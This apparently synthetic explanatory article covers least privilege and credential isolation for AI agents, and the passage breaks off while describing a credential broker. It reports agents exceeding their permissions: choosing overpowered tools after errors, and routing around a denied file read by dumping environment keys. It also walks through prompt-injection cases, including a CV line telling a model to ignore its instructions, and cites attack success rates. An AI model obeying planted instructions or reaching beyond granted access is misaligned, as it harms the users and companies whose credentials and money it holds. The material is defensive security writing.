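# Least privilege and credential isolation for AI agents

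## Agents, credentials and manipulation

Least privilege and credential isolation are two security controls that limit the damage an AI agent can do when someone manipulates it. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing a tool call, such as reading a file or sending an email, and receiving the result before it chooses the next. To act on other systems, the agent needs credentials, which are secrets such as passwords, API keys and tokens that a service accepts as proof of authority. Much of what an agent reads comes from strangers, who can write text that the model follows as if its user had written it. Least privilege gives the agent only the authority its present task needs. Credential isolation lets the agent use a credential without being able to read it.

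A company's invoice assistant might have three tools. One reads the mailbox where suppliers send bills, one looks up purchase orders and supplier bank details in the company's records, and one makes payments through the bank's API. Each tool needs its own credential. Anyone who knows the mailbox's address can send text to the model.

### One turn of the loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works through a task, and the invoice assistant would follow the same steps. A clerk asks the assistant to pay whatever is due today. The harness, the ordinary program around the model, combines this request with standing instructions and a list of tools into a single text, the prompt, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, in this case to fetch new email. The harness carries out the call,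 appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt to the model. This repeats until the model returns an answer with no tool call, which may take hundreds of calls.

The model only produces text, and the harness and tools carry out the actions. Whatever a tool returns becomes part of the model's context, the text the model reads at each step, so a supplier's email ends up in the same sequence as the clerk's request. Codex labels the parts of its prompt by role to indicate how much weight the model should give each one, but the labels work only to the extent that training makes the model follow them.

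The worst place for the key to the bank's interface is the model's context, because the model can then repeat it in any output, including the arguments of a tool call. A key ends up in the context when someone pastes it into the instructions or when a tool returns a file that contains it.

More often the key is in the process environment, a set of named values that a program receives when it starts and normally passes on to every program it launches. *Secure agent setup*, a guide from the open-source project Apache Magpie, describes an agent session that inherits keys for Anthropic, GitHub and Amazon from the developer's command line. The agent never reads them, but a command that it starts does. Keys are also stored in files on disk. The same guide warns that the agent's file-reading tool will bring a secret into the context if the file is inside the project, so a single tool call can expose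 the key to the model.

The remaining option is a separate service behind a boundary that the agent's code cannot cross. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes a hosted product that runs the harness apart from the sandbox (the restricted environment where the agent's code executes) and gives the sandbox no access to credentials. Anthropic points out that a credential that never enters the sandbox cannot be stolen from it, whether the cause is an attacker, a careless user or a model that finds an unexpected route to its goal.

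### Bearer credentials and scopes

Where a key is stored matters because most keys are bearer credentials, which work for anyone who holds them, from any machine. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) lists what a coding agent typically inherits from a developer's computer, including a remote login key, a GitHub token and a cloud account profile. Someone who copies the bank key can send payment orders from another country, without using the invoice assistant, until the company notices and revokes the key.

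A stolen credential's scope determines what a thief can do with it. Scope is the set of operations and objects for which a service accepts the credential. One token might permit reading a single mailbox, while another might permit reading, sending and deleting in every mailbox the company has. The service enforces the scope, so the limit holds no matter who presents the token. Limiting a token's scope is separate from keeping it secret, and doing one does not achieve the other.

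Credentials also differ in how long they last. OAuth is a protocol that lets a user grant a program limited access without sharing a password. It can supply short-lived tokens with a narrow scope, as Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) explains. These are still bearer tokens by default, Ganesan notes, but a stolen one soon expires. A static API key usually works until someone revokes it, and people often don't. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* reports that more than 64% of the leaked credentials that were valid in 2022 were still valid when retested in January 2026.

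### Prompt injection

In a prompt injection, an attacker plants text in what an agent reads, and the model follows it as if it were an instruction. David C gives a mild example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025. A recruiter's system asks a model to score each CV against a job's requirements. One candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve them for interview, and the model does so.

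SQL injection exploits the same confusion between data and commands. An attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers solved this with parameterised queries, which fix the structure of the command before the user's input is added, so the database cannot parse the input as a command. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, explain that this solution does not carry over because natural language lacks the grammar that separates commands from data in SQL, and developers train models to follow instructions wherever they appear. David C makes the same point about how the model works, since it only predicts what comes next in a stretch of text. Training a model to rank instructions above data, or marking the data with special symbols, adds a distinction that the underlying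 mechanism does not have.

Forbidding models from taking any instruction from what they read would not help either. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) observe in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* that agents need to pick up new instructions as they work. For instance, an agent can't learn to use a tool unless the tool's documentation changes how the agent behaves.

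In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues broke most of twelve published defences more than 90% of the time, by adapting their attacks to each defence. Earlier tests, which used fixed lists of attacks, had found attack success near zero for most of the twelve. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports more than 20,000 adaptive attacks on nine defence configurations, in which every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in ordinary application code, which checked the model's responses before delivery, let nothing through in 15,000 attacks.

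Human attackers can also manipulate agents. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attack attempts on 13 models. They succeeded 8,648 times, with success rates ranging from 0.5% to 8.5% depending on the model. An attack counted only if the agent took the target action and its final reply passed tests such as giving the user no sign of trouble. In one scenario, a user asks an email assistant for urgent messages, and a planted marketing email makes the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The contestants saw the conversation in advance and knew the exact action to aim for, so real attackers would probably succeed less often per attempt.

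Models have since improved a great deal. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI trained an automated attacker with computing power on the scale of the company's largest reinforcement-learning runs, and used it to harden GPT-5.6. They still describe robustness as "far from solved". More recently, in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind set sixteen cooperating agents to search for working injections in 100 scenarios. Gemini 4 Argon, the most robust of the seven models they tested, resisted in 87% of scenarios when the attackers had 150 tries and in 66% when they had 320. Weaker attacking models had almost no success against it in 150 tries. A robustness score therefore depends partly on the strength of the attacker, and attackers' models are improving too.

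Kurakin and colleagues switched off the defences that Google places outside the model and chose harmless goals, such as logging a patient's blood pressure in the middle of a tutoring task. A model might refuse openly harmful requests more often. That would do little to protect the invoice assistant, though, because it is meant to pay suppliers.

Attacks are more likely to succeed when the attacker can try repeatedly. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, in coding tasks, where attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, a hundred attempts would succeed at least once 99% of the time, so some scenarios are evidently much harder to attack than others. Even so, an attacker can send many emails for free and needs only one to work.

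Hardening the model is still well worth doing because it reduces the number of incidents, but it can't cap the harm when an attack gets through. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reaches the same view from experience with real attacks, which increasingly resemble the tricks that con artists play on people. Detecting such a message is as hard as detecting a lie, often without the context needed to judge it, and OpenAI recommends designing the system to limit the effect of a successful manipulation.

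Designers therefore ask how much harm a successful manipulation can do. David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. Here, the invoice assistant would be using the company's payment authority on behalf of whoever wrote the email. He advises designers to assume the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. Those tools account for most of the agent's reach, which is everything an attacker who controls the agent can cause to happen. Reach also includes whatever the attacker can do with secrets the agent can read. The greatest harm possible within that reach is the damage bound, which practitioners call the blast radius.

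### Text attackers and code attackers

How far an attack can reach depends on what the attacker controls. Ganesan distinguishes attackers who control text the agent reads from attackers who run malicious code on the same machine with the same user's rights, for example through the install script of a compromised software package. For the invoice assistant, a text attacker is anyone who can send it an email, and a code attacker might be someone who slipped a malicious update into a software library the assistant loads.

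An attacker who can only supply text has to act through the model. The model may refuse, and even if it complies, it can do only what its tools permit. An attacker who can run code can read the process environment and the files on disk directly. Training the model doesn't prevent this, and neither does a check inside the agent's own program, since the attacker's code may be able to switch it off. Protection against this attacker requires a boundary that the operating system or another machine enforces.

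An attacker who controls only text that an agent reads can sometimes get code to run. If the agent has a tool that runs arbitrary commands, an injected instruction can tell it to download and run a program, which Kurakin and colleagues name among the known aims of prompt injection. An attacker may also need no instruction. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks that feed an agent false data, such as a value for a sensitive financial parameter. For example, an attacker could send an invoice with the wrong account number, and a filter that looks for planted instructions would miss it because it contains none.

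### How agents hold credentials in practice

Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic released in November 2024. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to agents, and it often holds the credential for the service those tools use. *State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025), written for the security company Astrix, surveyed 5,205 open-source MCP server repositories.

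| Finding | Share |
|---|---|
| Servers that require credentials | 88% |
| Servers that rely on static API keys or personal access tokens | 53% |
| Servers that use OAuth | 8.5% |
| API keys that reach the server through environment variables | 79% |

These numbers are rough. A language model extracted them from README files, without looking at the code, and could not classify the credential type for 26.4% of servers. About 30% of the repositories did not contain a real server, so the percentages probably describe closer to 3,600 servers than 5,205. Astrix also sells a remedy for the problem it measured. Still, the gap between static keys and OAuth is too wide for these faults to easily explain. Part of the cause is that many services do not support OAuth, as Trail of Bits found, so servers that connect to them need an API key.

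GitGuardian counted 28.65 million new leaked keys and other secrets in public GitHub commits during 2025, 34% more than the year before. MCP configuration files contained 24,008 distinct secrets, of which 2,117 were valid. GitGuardian partly blames popular setup guides that tell users to put keys directly into those files. The company also examined data from 6,943 machines that a worm called Shai-Hulud had compromised in late 2025. It found 33,185 distinct secrets, an average of nearly five per machine, and 59% of the machines were automated build servers.

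Running a tool as an MCP server is not enough to keep its key from the agent. The server is a separate process, but it commonly runs on the same computer under the same user account. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox covers only Codex's own command tool, so MCP servers need their own protections. A company that built its invoice assistant by following a typical setup guide would have a mailbox token, a database password and a bank key in one configuration file, which any program the assistant starts could read.

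## Least privilege as a limit on what an agent can do

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) made least privilege one of eight principles for designing secure systems. Under this principle, every program and every user "should operate using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Its main purpose was to limit the damage from an accident or error. It also makes a misused privilege easier to investigate, because fewer programs hold that privilege.

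Least privilege limits what a program can do even if the program misbehaves, so it suits an agent that a stranger's email can manipulate. If the invoice assistant has no way to change payroll records, no email can cause it to change them.

Two more principles from Saltzer and Schroeder's list are important for agents. Under fail-safe defaults, a system refuses access unless a rule permits it. A mistake in a list of permissions tends to block legitimate work, so someone soon notices it, whereas a gap in a list of prohibitions can let an attacker through for years. Under complete mediation, the system checks every access to every object, and its designers are wary of reusing the result of an earlier check.

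### The dimensions of a privilege

A permission to make payments needs several limits, and an attacker can exploit any that is missing. One limit covers which tools the agent may call. Another covers the arguments, the values that the model fills in for each call, such as the payee and the amount. The objects that a call touches need their own limit because the arguments don't always name them. For example, a mailbox search takes only a keyword, but it may read every message the company has ever received.

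Frequency matters because a limit on each call does not limit the total. If the invoice assistant may pay up to €5,000 at a time, an attacker can have it make a hundred payments of €5,000, each of which passes the check.

Least privilege also applies to how long permissions last. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes authorizing each call correctly from keeping privileges to a minimum over their lifetime. A system could approve every payment correctly on Monday and still leave the assistant able to make payments that night, when the clerk has gone home and new email keeps arriving.

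*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) adds two more dimensions: how much of a tool's output the model can see, and how much authority an agent may pass to a sub-agent, a second agent that does part of the work.

### Hiding and refusing tools

The coarsest way to limit an agent is to choose which tools it has. A developer can leave a tool out of the list that the harness puts in the prompt. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) gives the example of an assistant asked to summarize an email. The assistant doesn't need tools that send, forward or delete messages, and if they are listed in its prompt while it reads an attacker's email, the only protection left is that the model may refuse to use them.

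Iyer and Babu built a system that changes the list of tools available to the model at each step. Each tool comes with a description of what must be true before it runs and what becomes true afterwards. The system uses these descriptions to plan a sequence of tool calls that reaches the user's goal, preferring sequences without risky tools, and shows the model only the tools for the next step. For example, it hides a tool that sends email until a trusted step has confirmed the recipient.

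The test used 100 tools and 240 attacks on tasks where a risky tool looked useful before anyone had authorized it. The agent was a simple program that obeyed every injection it could. Every attack succeeded when the agent was shown all 100 tools, 26 of which were risky, and none succeeded when it was shown the changing list. Seven commercially hosted language models, including Claude Opus 4 and Amazon's Nova Premier, also made no risky calls under attack, but no model could have done so because the software accepted calls only to tools on the current list. The defence failed when the injected text could forge the confirmation.

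Hiding a tool from the model protects nothing unless something outside the model also refuses calls to it, because an attacker could put the tool's name in an email and the model could call it anyway. Refusing calls works even if the tool is visible, but with hiding, the model wastes fewer steps on calls that will fail and the prompt is shorter. In Iyer and Babu's test, listing every tool took about 22 times as much text per task as their system's lists did.

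Developers can restrict an agent's access somewhat more precisely by splitting a tool into parts, such as one function that approves a payment and another that makes it. The restriction still doesn't depend on the contents of a call, so an agent that has the payment function can pay anyone.

### Narrowing a token's scope

Developers can also narrow the scope of the agent's token, and the service enforces that scope. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (Alhindi, 2026) describes an attack on an agent that was reading public issue reports on GitHub. One report contained an instruction to copy data out of private repositories, and the agent followed it because its token covered every repository the user had. With a token for the public repository alone, the agent could not have followed the instruction.

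A scope can limit an agent only in the ways the service supports. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) points out that an OAuth scope covers a kind of operation, such as starting a transfer, regardless of the recipient or the amount. A token that lets the invoice assistant pay a supplier €40 will usually also let it pay a stranger €40,000.

Choosing the narrowest scopes by hand is tedious, so *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) automates the work for agents that operate on people's accounts. According to *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026), MiniScope works out which OAuth scopes contain which others, assigns costs, and solves an optimization problem to choose among those that remain. *Incomparable Minima* also points out that there may be no single smallest set of permissions. For example, a task might be possible either with permission to read a whole mailbox or with permission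 to read and delete messages in one folder. Neither permission contains the other, so somebody has to judge which is less dangerous, and MiniScope's costs stand in for that judgement.

### Checking each call

Per-call authorization is the finest of these mechanisms. A program between the agent and its tools compares each call, including its arguments, with a policy and either runs it or refuses. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, built a system of this kind and illustrate it with an agent that a user asks to work through a to-do list in an email. The list tells the agent to summarize recent emails and post the summary to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service, where the user's name is alice. In Progent's notation, the rule for the last step looks like this:

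```
allow send_slack_msg
  when { to == "alice" },
  fallback return "Recipient not allowed"
```

The rule permits calls to one tool only when the argument `to` is alice. The fallback specifies what happens when Progent refuses a call. Here the agent receives an error message and can continue the rest of the task, but a developer could choose to stop the agent or ask the user instead.

When the agent calls a tool, Progent collects all the rules for that tool and tests those that forbid the call before those that allow it. It applies the first rule whose conditions hold. If none hold, or no rule mentions the tool, Progent blocks the call, following Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe default. In the example, one of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to eve@evil.com. The policy has no rule for sending email, so the forwarding fails and the summary still reaches Slack.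 The check doesn't use a language model, so injected instructions can't override it.

The rule leaves the text of the message open, and an injected instruction could still put false statements into the summary. Every rule leaves something open in this way. A rule for the invoice assistant might be:

```
allow make_payment
  when { payee in [approved accounts] and amount <= 5000 }
```

This stops payments to strangers, provided the list of accounts comes from the company's supplier records and not from anything the model has read. It doesn't stop the assistant from paying a real supplier for goods that never arrived. It also doesn't limit the number of payments, because Progent's conditions refer only to the arguments of the call being checked. A limit on the daily total would need a separate counter.

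Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives an agent everyday tasks in simulated bank, chat, travel and office accounts and hides attackers' instructions in what the tools return. With GPT-4o as the agent, attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without a defence and 1.0% with Progent, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before. With a cruder defence, in which a model picks the tools for a task and removes the rest, more attacks succeeded than with Progent and the agent completed fewer tasks. Shi and colleagues attribute this to the cruder defence ignoring the arguments of tool calls, so that it must either remove a tool the task might need or allow every use of it.

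### What agent frameworks check by default

Most developers build agents on a framework that supplies the agent loop. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examines the public source code of three: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe. It looks for any point between the model's request and the tool's execution where the framework checks the actual values in the call against a policy and refuses the call if the check fails.

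All three frameworks let the developer choose which tools an agent has, but none authorizes individual calls unless the developer adds that check. They commonly check the form of a call, so a framework may reject an amount that isn't a number but accept a thief's account number, which has the same form as a supplier's. With Stripe's toolkit, the scope of the Stripe key can also exclude whole kinds of operation, but within that scope the toolkit passes on whatever amount and customer the model supplies.

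Mellafe Zuvic gave LangChain a fixed model output with a call to change a merchant's payout account to an attacker's. LangChain ran the call against a simulated payment system, and the account changed. ScopeGate, a checker Mellafe Zuvic wrote, blocked the same call because the new account was not on a list of verified accounts.

The audit covers default settings, not how many companies keep them. Mellafe Zuvic has a product to promote, but the audit lists the exact code versions, so anyone can verify it. Adding a check is not hard. Shi and colleagues connected Progent to LangChain as an add-on, and LangChain also lets developers require a person's approval. The lack of a default check probably matters most for agents that run on cheap models. In a companion test, twelve low-cost models attempted an unauthorized call in 60% of attacks on average, compared with 19% for fifteen flagship models.

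A check can itself have bugs. An early version of ScopeGate enforced its payment ceiling by testing whether the amount was greater than the limit. That test is always false for "not a number", a special value in programming languages, so a payment of that amount passed. One of Mellafe Zuvic's 48 prepared attempts to bypass the checker exposed the error. The corrected version refused all 48, and also all 29 unauthorized calls from a model that received the reason for each refusal and tried again. It allowed all ten legitimate calls, but ten is too few to estimate how often it would wrongly refuse calls in real work.

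### How much whole-tool limits achieve

A developer who keeps the frameworks' defaults can still limit which tools the agent has, and Alhindi measured how much this helps. The experiment used seL4, a small operating-system kernel whose code researchers have proved correct for certain configurations. A program on seL4 can act only through capabilities, which are unforgeable references it must be given. Alhindi ran the agent as an isolated program with a separate capability for each function it was allowed to call, so the kernel blocked everything else.

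The agent ran on gpt-4o-mini, an older and smaller OpenAI model. Alhindi used AgentDojo's banking and Slack tasks, which provide 249 cases with an attack and 37 tasks without one, and ran each three times. In one configuration the agent held capabilities for every function, and in the other it held capabilities only for the functions in AgentDojo's reference solution for the task. The model saw descriptions of every function in both configurations, so they differed only in what the kernel allowed.

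| Result | All functions | Only the task's functions |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded | 48% | 7% |
| Tasks done under attack | 46% | 43% |
| Tasks done without an attack | 68% | 58% |

Moving the agent to seL4 made little difference by itself, since attacks succeeded 52% of the time in the ordinary version of AgentDojo. The limits reduced the success rate to 7%. During the attacks, the model tried 2,095 times to call functions it had no access to, and the kernel refused every call.

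Chance also played a part. Of the 358 attacks that succeeded when the agent had access to every function, the kernel stopped 233 by refusing a function the attack needed. Another 90 failed without a refusal, for instance because the model happened to ignore the injection on that run. The other 35 succeeded again, as did 17 attacks that had failed the first time.

Alhindi removed this element of luck by replacing the model with a script that made every call the attack required, as an attacker who controlled the agent's code could do. The script succeeded in 248 of the 249 cases when all functions were available. When only the task's functions were available, the kernel stopped 181 of those 248 (73%) and 67 (27%) got through. The 27% is a better guide to the damage bound than the 7%, because it doesn't depend on how easily an attacker can fool one model or how many attempts that takes.

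Every attack that succeeded, with the model or the script, used only functions that the user's own task needed. About half of the 52 that succeeded with the model sent money to the attacker, using a function the agent had because it needed to pay a bill. Per-call authorization could stop many of these attacks if the policy identifies the right recipient, but it can't stop them all. Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that stay within the privileges a task requires, such as persuading a shopping agent to prefer the attacker's product among several valid options.

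The limits may make an agent complete fewer tasks. Alhindi found that the fall in completed tasks from 68% to 58% was not statistically significant (p = 0.267), but a test on only 37 tasks could easily miss a real loss of ten points. Some tasks failed because the model tried to call a function that it could see but not use, so hiding those functions might recover part of the loss. The limits were also as tight as they could be, because they came from a known solution to each task. Alhindi expects that someone who had to choose the functions before seeing the task would grant more of them and let more attacks through.

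### Agents that choose more privilege than they need

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether capable agents pick the narrower tool when nothing forces them to. Its benchmark, ToolPrivBench, has 544 simulated tasks, each with six tools that can each complete the task alone. Three are ordinary tools and three have more power than the task needs. In one task, the user asks the agent to record an employee's new manager. The ordinary tools go through the personnel system, with its validation and audit log, while one of the more powerful tools writes directly to the database. The test involves no attacker, but the first call to each ordinary tool returns a temporary error, such as a notice that the service is down for maintenance.

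Yang and colleagues counted how often agents used a powerful tool before they had tried every ordinary one. Six of the eleven models did so in more than 30% of tasks, and the small open model Qwen3-8B did so in 64.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Errors made the behaviour more common. GPT-5.2 used a powerful tool as its first choice in 5 tasks, in 13 after one ordinary tool had failed, and in 35 after two had failed.

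Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, reran the benchmark on eight models and found that this count misses many unnecessary uses of powerful tools. It excludes cases in which an agent tries each of the three ordinary tools once and then uses a powerful one, even though retrying any ordinary tool would have worked. Kimi K2.5 used a powerful tool too early in 18% of tasks, but used one at some point in 87%. Results for some models also differed widely from the original ones. Llama-3.1-8B scored 12.9%, compared with 55.9% in Yang and colleagues' test, partly because it often responded to an error by calling a tool that didn't exist.

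Training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't reliably stop it from using powerful tools unnecessarily. Yang and colleagues applied one such method to two small models, and both became far more likely to refuse harmful tasks. Unnecessary use of powerful tools fell slightly in one (from 68.8% to 62.5%) but rose in the other (from 50.4% to 60.7%). Training a model to choose the weaker tool worked better and lowered Qwen3-8B's rate of unnecessary use to 27%.

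Parkinson and colleagues tried labelling each tool with its privilege level. On most models, the labels mainly delayed the use of a powerful tool until each ordinary tool had failed once. Adding an instruction to prefer minimal permissions and retry at the same privilege level worked better. With both the labels and the instruction, Qwen3.5-397B completed 51.1% of tasks without a powerful tool, up from 18.8%. But even with the best combination, five of the eight models completed fewer than a third of tasks without one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely used a powerful tool but usually stopped and reported the errors, so it finished only about a fifth of the tasks under the default prompt.

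Newer models may choose better, but an attacker who has taken over a model's decisions can override its preference for weak tools. These results mainly show that mistakes can do more damage than necessary even when no one is attacking, because an agent with access to a powerful tool will sometimes use it when an ordinary one fails.

### Tasks that nobody can specify in advance

The main objection to least privilege for agents is that someone must know what a task needs before the agent begins. This is realistic for the invoice assistant, which does the same job every day, but much less so for a general assistant or a coding agent, which people value for working out the steps itself. *Authorization Architectures* notes that this flexibility tempts developers to give agents broad tools and credentials at the start.

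In Shi and colleagues' example, nobody could tell from the request that the agent would need Slack until it read the to-do list in the email. The legitimate instruction to post on Slack and the malicious instruction to forward the inbox both reached the agent as text in an email. A policy that allows everything such a list might ask for would block few attacks, but a policy written for this list would fail on the next one.

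Progent has a language model write a policy for each task. The model writes the initial policy using only the user's request and the available tools, so an attacker has had no chance to influence it. In the AgentDojo tests, this initial policy alone cut successful attacks from 39.9% to 2.5%. As the agent works, the model can propose changes to the policy based on what the tools return, which may include an attacker's text. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticized an earlier version of Progent because planted text could cause these updates to loosen the policy.

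The current version deals with this by requiring approval for policy changes that add permissions. When the model proposes a new policy, a solver (a program that settles logical questions exactly) checks whether it allows any call that the old policy didn't. A change that restricts Slack messages to alice allows no new calls, so it takes effect at once, but adding a rule for sending email requires approval. The set of permitted calls therefore can't grow without approval, even if an attacker has completely fooled the model that writes the policy.

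The weakness is that the system relies on users to approve expansions of the policy. Only 6% of the proposed changes in the tests needed approval, so a user would see few requests. No attack succeeded when a person reviewed the initial policy and every expansion, but Shi and colleagues acknowledge that users make mistakes, and a busy clerk may be less careful than a reviewer in an experiment. The 1.0% success rate is also weaker evidence for the solver than it appears, because the system in that experiment approved every expansion automatically to imitate a careless user. The solver therefore didn't prevent anything, and the figure shows how rarely the benchmark's attacks misled the policy-writing model. Shi and colleagues report that Progent also substantially reduced the success of an attack adapted to exploit user mistakes, but attackers with more time to work on the policy writer might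 do better.

Mellafe Zuvic holds that no part of a policy should ever come from a model's output, because an injection that corrupts a call could also corrupt the policy used to check it. This is a good reason to distrust policy changes that a model proposes after the agent has read untrusted text. It is a weaker objection to a policy the model writes from the user's request alone, where the risk is error rather than attack. The rule would also require people to write every policy by hand, which brings back the original problem for open-ended tasks.

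*Authority Is Not a String* (2026) takes a position between the two. Its system for coding agents, CapScope, predicts what access the task will need before the agent reads any of the project's files, and the surrounding program turns this prediction into a limit for the whole task. Sub-agents can receive only part of what this limit allows. Because the limit is set before the agent reads the project, an attacker's text in the files cannot raise it, but the agent also cannot get more access if it later finds that the task legitimately needs it.

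*Beyond OAuth* tries to turn the user's request into rules precise enough to enforce. Its system, PAuth, works out the specific operations and arguments the request implies, then checks calls against them. On a benchmark that included AgentDojo, it allowed every legitimate task and blocked every malicious call. *Authorization Architectures* objects that requests can be ambiguous, and that a manipulated prompt might call for more authority than the user intended. An ordinary request such as "Pay whatever is due today" names no supplier or amount, so those details have to come from somewhere else.

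Another approach is to give an agent few permissions at first and let it request more when necessary. The Model Context Protocol recommends this for token scopes, as *Incomparable Minima* notes. Nobody has to predict which permissions the agent will need, but each request interrupts the user, and permissions accumulate unless they are also revoked. *Authorization Architectures* recommends judging any such system by how often it refuses legitimate calls, how much work it gives users and how much delay it adds, as well as by the attacks it stops. It finds that researchers have not yet agreed on how to do this, which makes the drawbacks of different proposals hard to compare.

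Even for an open-ended task, a company usually knows some things the agent should never do. Progent lets the company write these down as fixed rules. The system applies them before the policy for the task, and no generated policy can override them. A company could forbid payments to any account outside its supplier list, whatever the clerk asks the assistant to do. A genuine new supplier would then have to wait until a person adds its account.

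## Credential isolation as a limit on what an agent can see

A limit of €5,000 per payment works only if every payment passes through the program that enforces the limit. An attacker who obtains the bank key can skip that program. Credential isolation prevents this by letting the agent use a credential without holding it. The invoice assistant can have a payment order sent to the bank with the key attached, but neither the model nor any code the agent runs can read the key.

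Companies have long kept encryption keys in services that perform operations with a key and never release it. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) points out that those services assume the program requesting an operation is trustworthy. Credential isolation has to hold even when an attacker controls what the agent requests. It also has to cover anything that would work in the secret's place, such as a reusable session token.

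Keeping a key out of an agent's context is much easier than removing it once it has entered. In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) show that the conversation history, logs, memory stores, generated code and error messages can each keep a copy of a pasted key. Most of these are designed to keep what they receive. Keeping the key out of both the context and the agent's environment prevents most of those copies from being made.

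### Measures that leave the secret readable

The easiest substitute for isolation is to give the model the key and tell it to keep the key secret. Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, gave eight commercial models a secret number and told them to protect it. All eight refused every direct request, but their answers to harmless, unrelated requests varied slightly with the secret. A trained decoder recovered short numbers from most of the models, so a model's refusal to reveal a secret doesn't prove that nothing leaked. With Claude Opus 4.6, a longer and more detailed confidentiality instruction made the leak worse. The decoder was less accurate on longer numbers, and an API key is much longer than any secret in the test, so an attacker probably couldn't recover a whole key this way.

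Developers often put the same instruction in a file that a coding agent reads at the start of a session. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) calls a line such as "do not read secrets" a preference rather than enforcement. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, tested a 278-word rules file on several coding agents. Without the file, OpenCode running a DeepSeek model found an access token in the repository and used it in all five runs. With the file, it tried to use a found token in one of five runs, and a filter outside the agent blocked the attempt. Five runs are too few to measure the file's effect, and Dhuri concludes that the file acted as advice.

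Ignore files and deny lists block some reads. An ignore file names files that a coding tool should leave alone, and a deny list names commands and paths that the harness refuses. In *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not*, Roy (2026) wanted an agent to build a physics program without reading certain proprietary source files. This is much like hiding a key from a program that has to use it. Roy listed fifteen ways a file's contents could reach the agent and worked out which ones the deny list and the operating-system sandbox would stop.

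| Protection | Routes |
|---|---|
| Deny list and sandbox | 2 |
| Sandbox only | 7 |
| Deny list only | 1 |
| Neither | 5 |

The five open routes include a tool server that reads the file and a git command that prints an earlier version of it. Roy tried only two of the fifteen routes and inferred the results for the rest from documentation and the command line's behaviour, so the table describes one configuration and does not measure how often attacks would succeed. The deny list grew from 14 rules to 586 in five weeks without closing the five open routes. Roy also quotes GitHub's statement that its file exclusions don't apply to Copilot's agent mode, and a similar warning from Cursor, another coding tool, about its agent's terminal and MCP tools.

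Redaction removes secrets from text before a model or a log receives it, so it depends on recognising them. The handbook describes a filter that identifies a credential by its name or by the shape of its value. The filter leaves GitHub tokens in place and misses any secret that doesn't look like one. Scanners that search code for leaked keys can miss secrets for a different reason. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) observes that an agent can leak a secret in temporary output that is never saved in a form a scanner could check. A script can put its key in the model's context just by printing it while running, and *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) finds that existing detectors do not cover this route.

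*Ring-0 by Default* (2026) counts keeping a key in the process environment as no isolation at all, since everything the agent starts inherits the key. This arrangement is easy to mistake for isolation because the key never appears in the prompt. Agents sometimes expose such keys without any attacker. Dhuri's test setup accidentally left four companies' API keys in every agent's environment, and in one run the agent listed its environment and printed all four. In an example from *Agent Meltdowns* (2026), a user asked an agent for a value in a file the agent had no permission to read. The agent looked for another way to get the value, listed its environment and exposed an OpenAI key.

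A harness can remove environment variables whose names suggest they hold secrets before it runs each command. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) notes the drawback that a tool that needs a token must then get it through an explicit approval. Once the tool has the token, the risk of exposure returns for that tool.

### One request through a broker

A broker is a trusted component outside the agent that holds credentials and adds them to the requests it forwards, so a tool can make authenticated requests without receiving the token. Vendors usually call it a credential proxy.

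Suppose an administrator sets up a broker for the invoice assistant. The administrator stores the bank key with the broker, outside the sandbox, and records that only the bank's host may receive it. Inside the sandbox, the variable that would normally contain the key contains a meaningless placeholder string. In the system that Docker's *Manage credentials* describes, the placeholder can be the text "proxy-managed". Some client programs check a key's format before they send anything, so varlock's *Credential proxy*, the documentation for a secrets tool, shows how to give the placeholder the same format as a real key.

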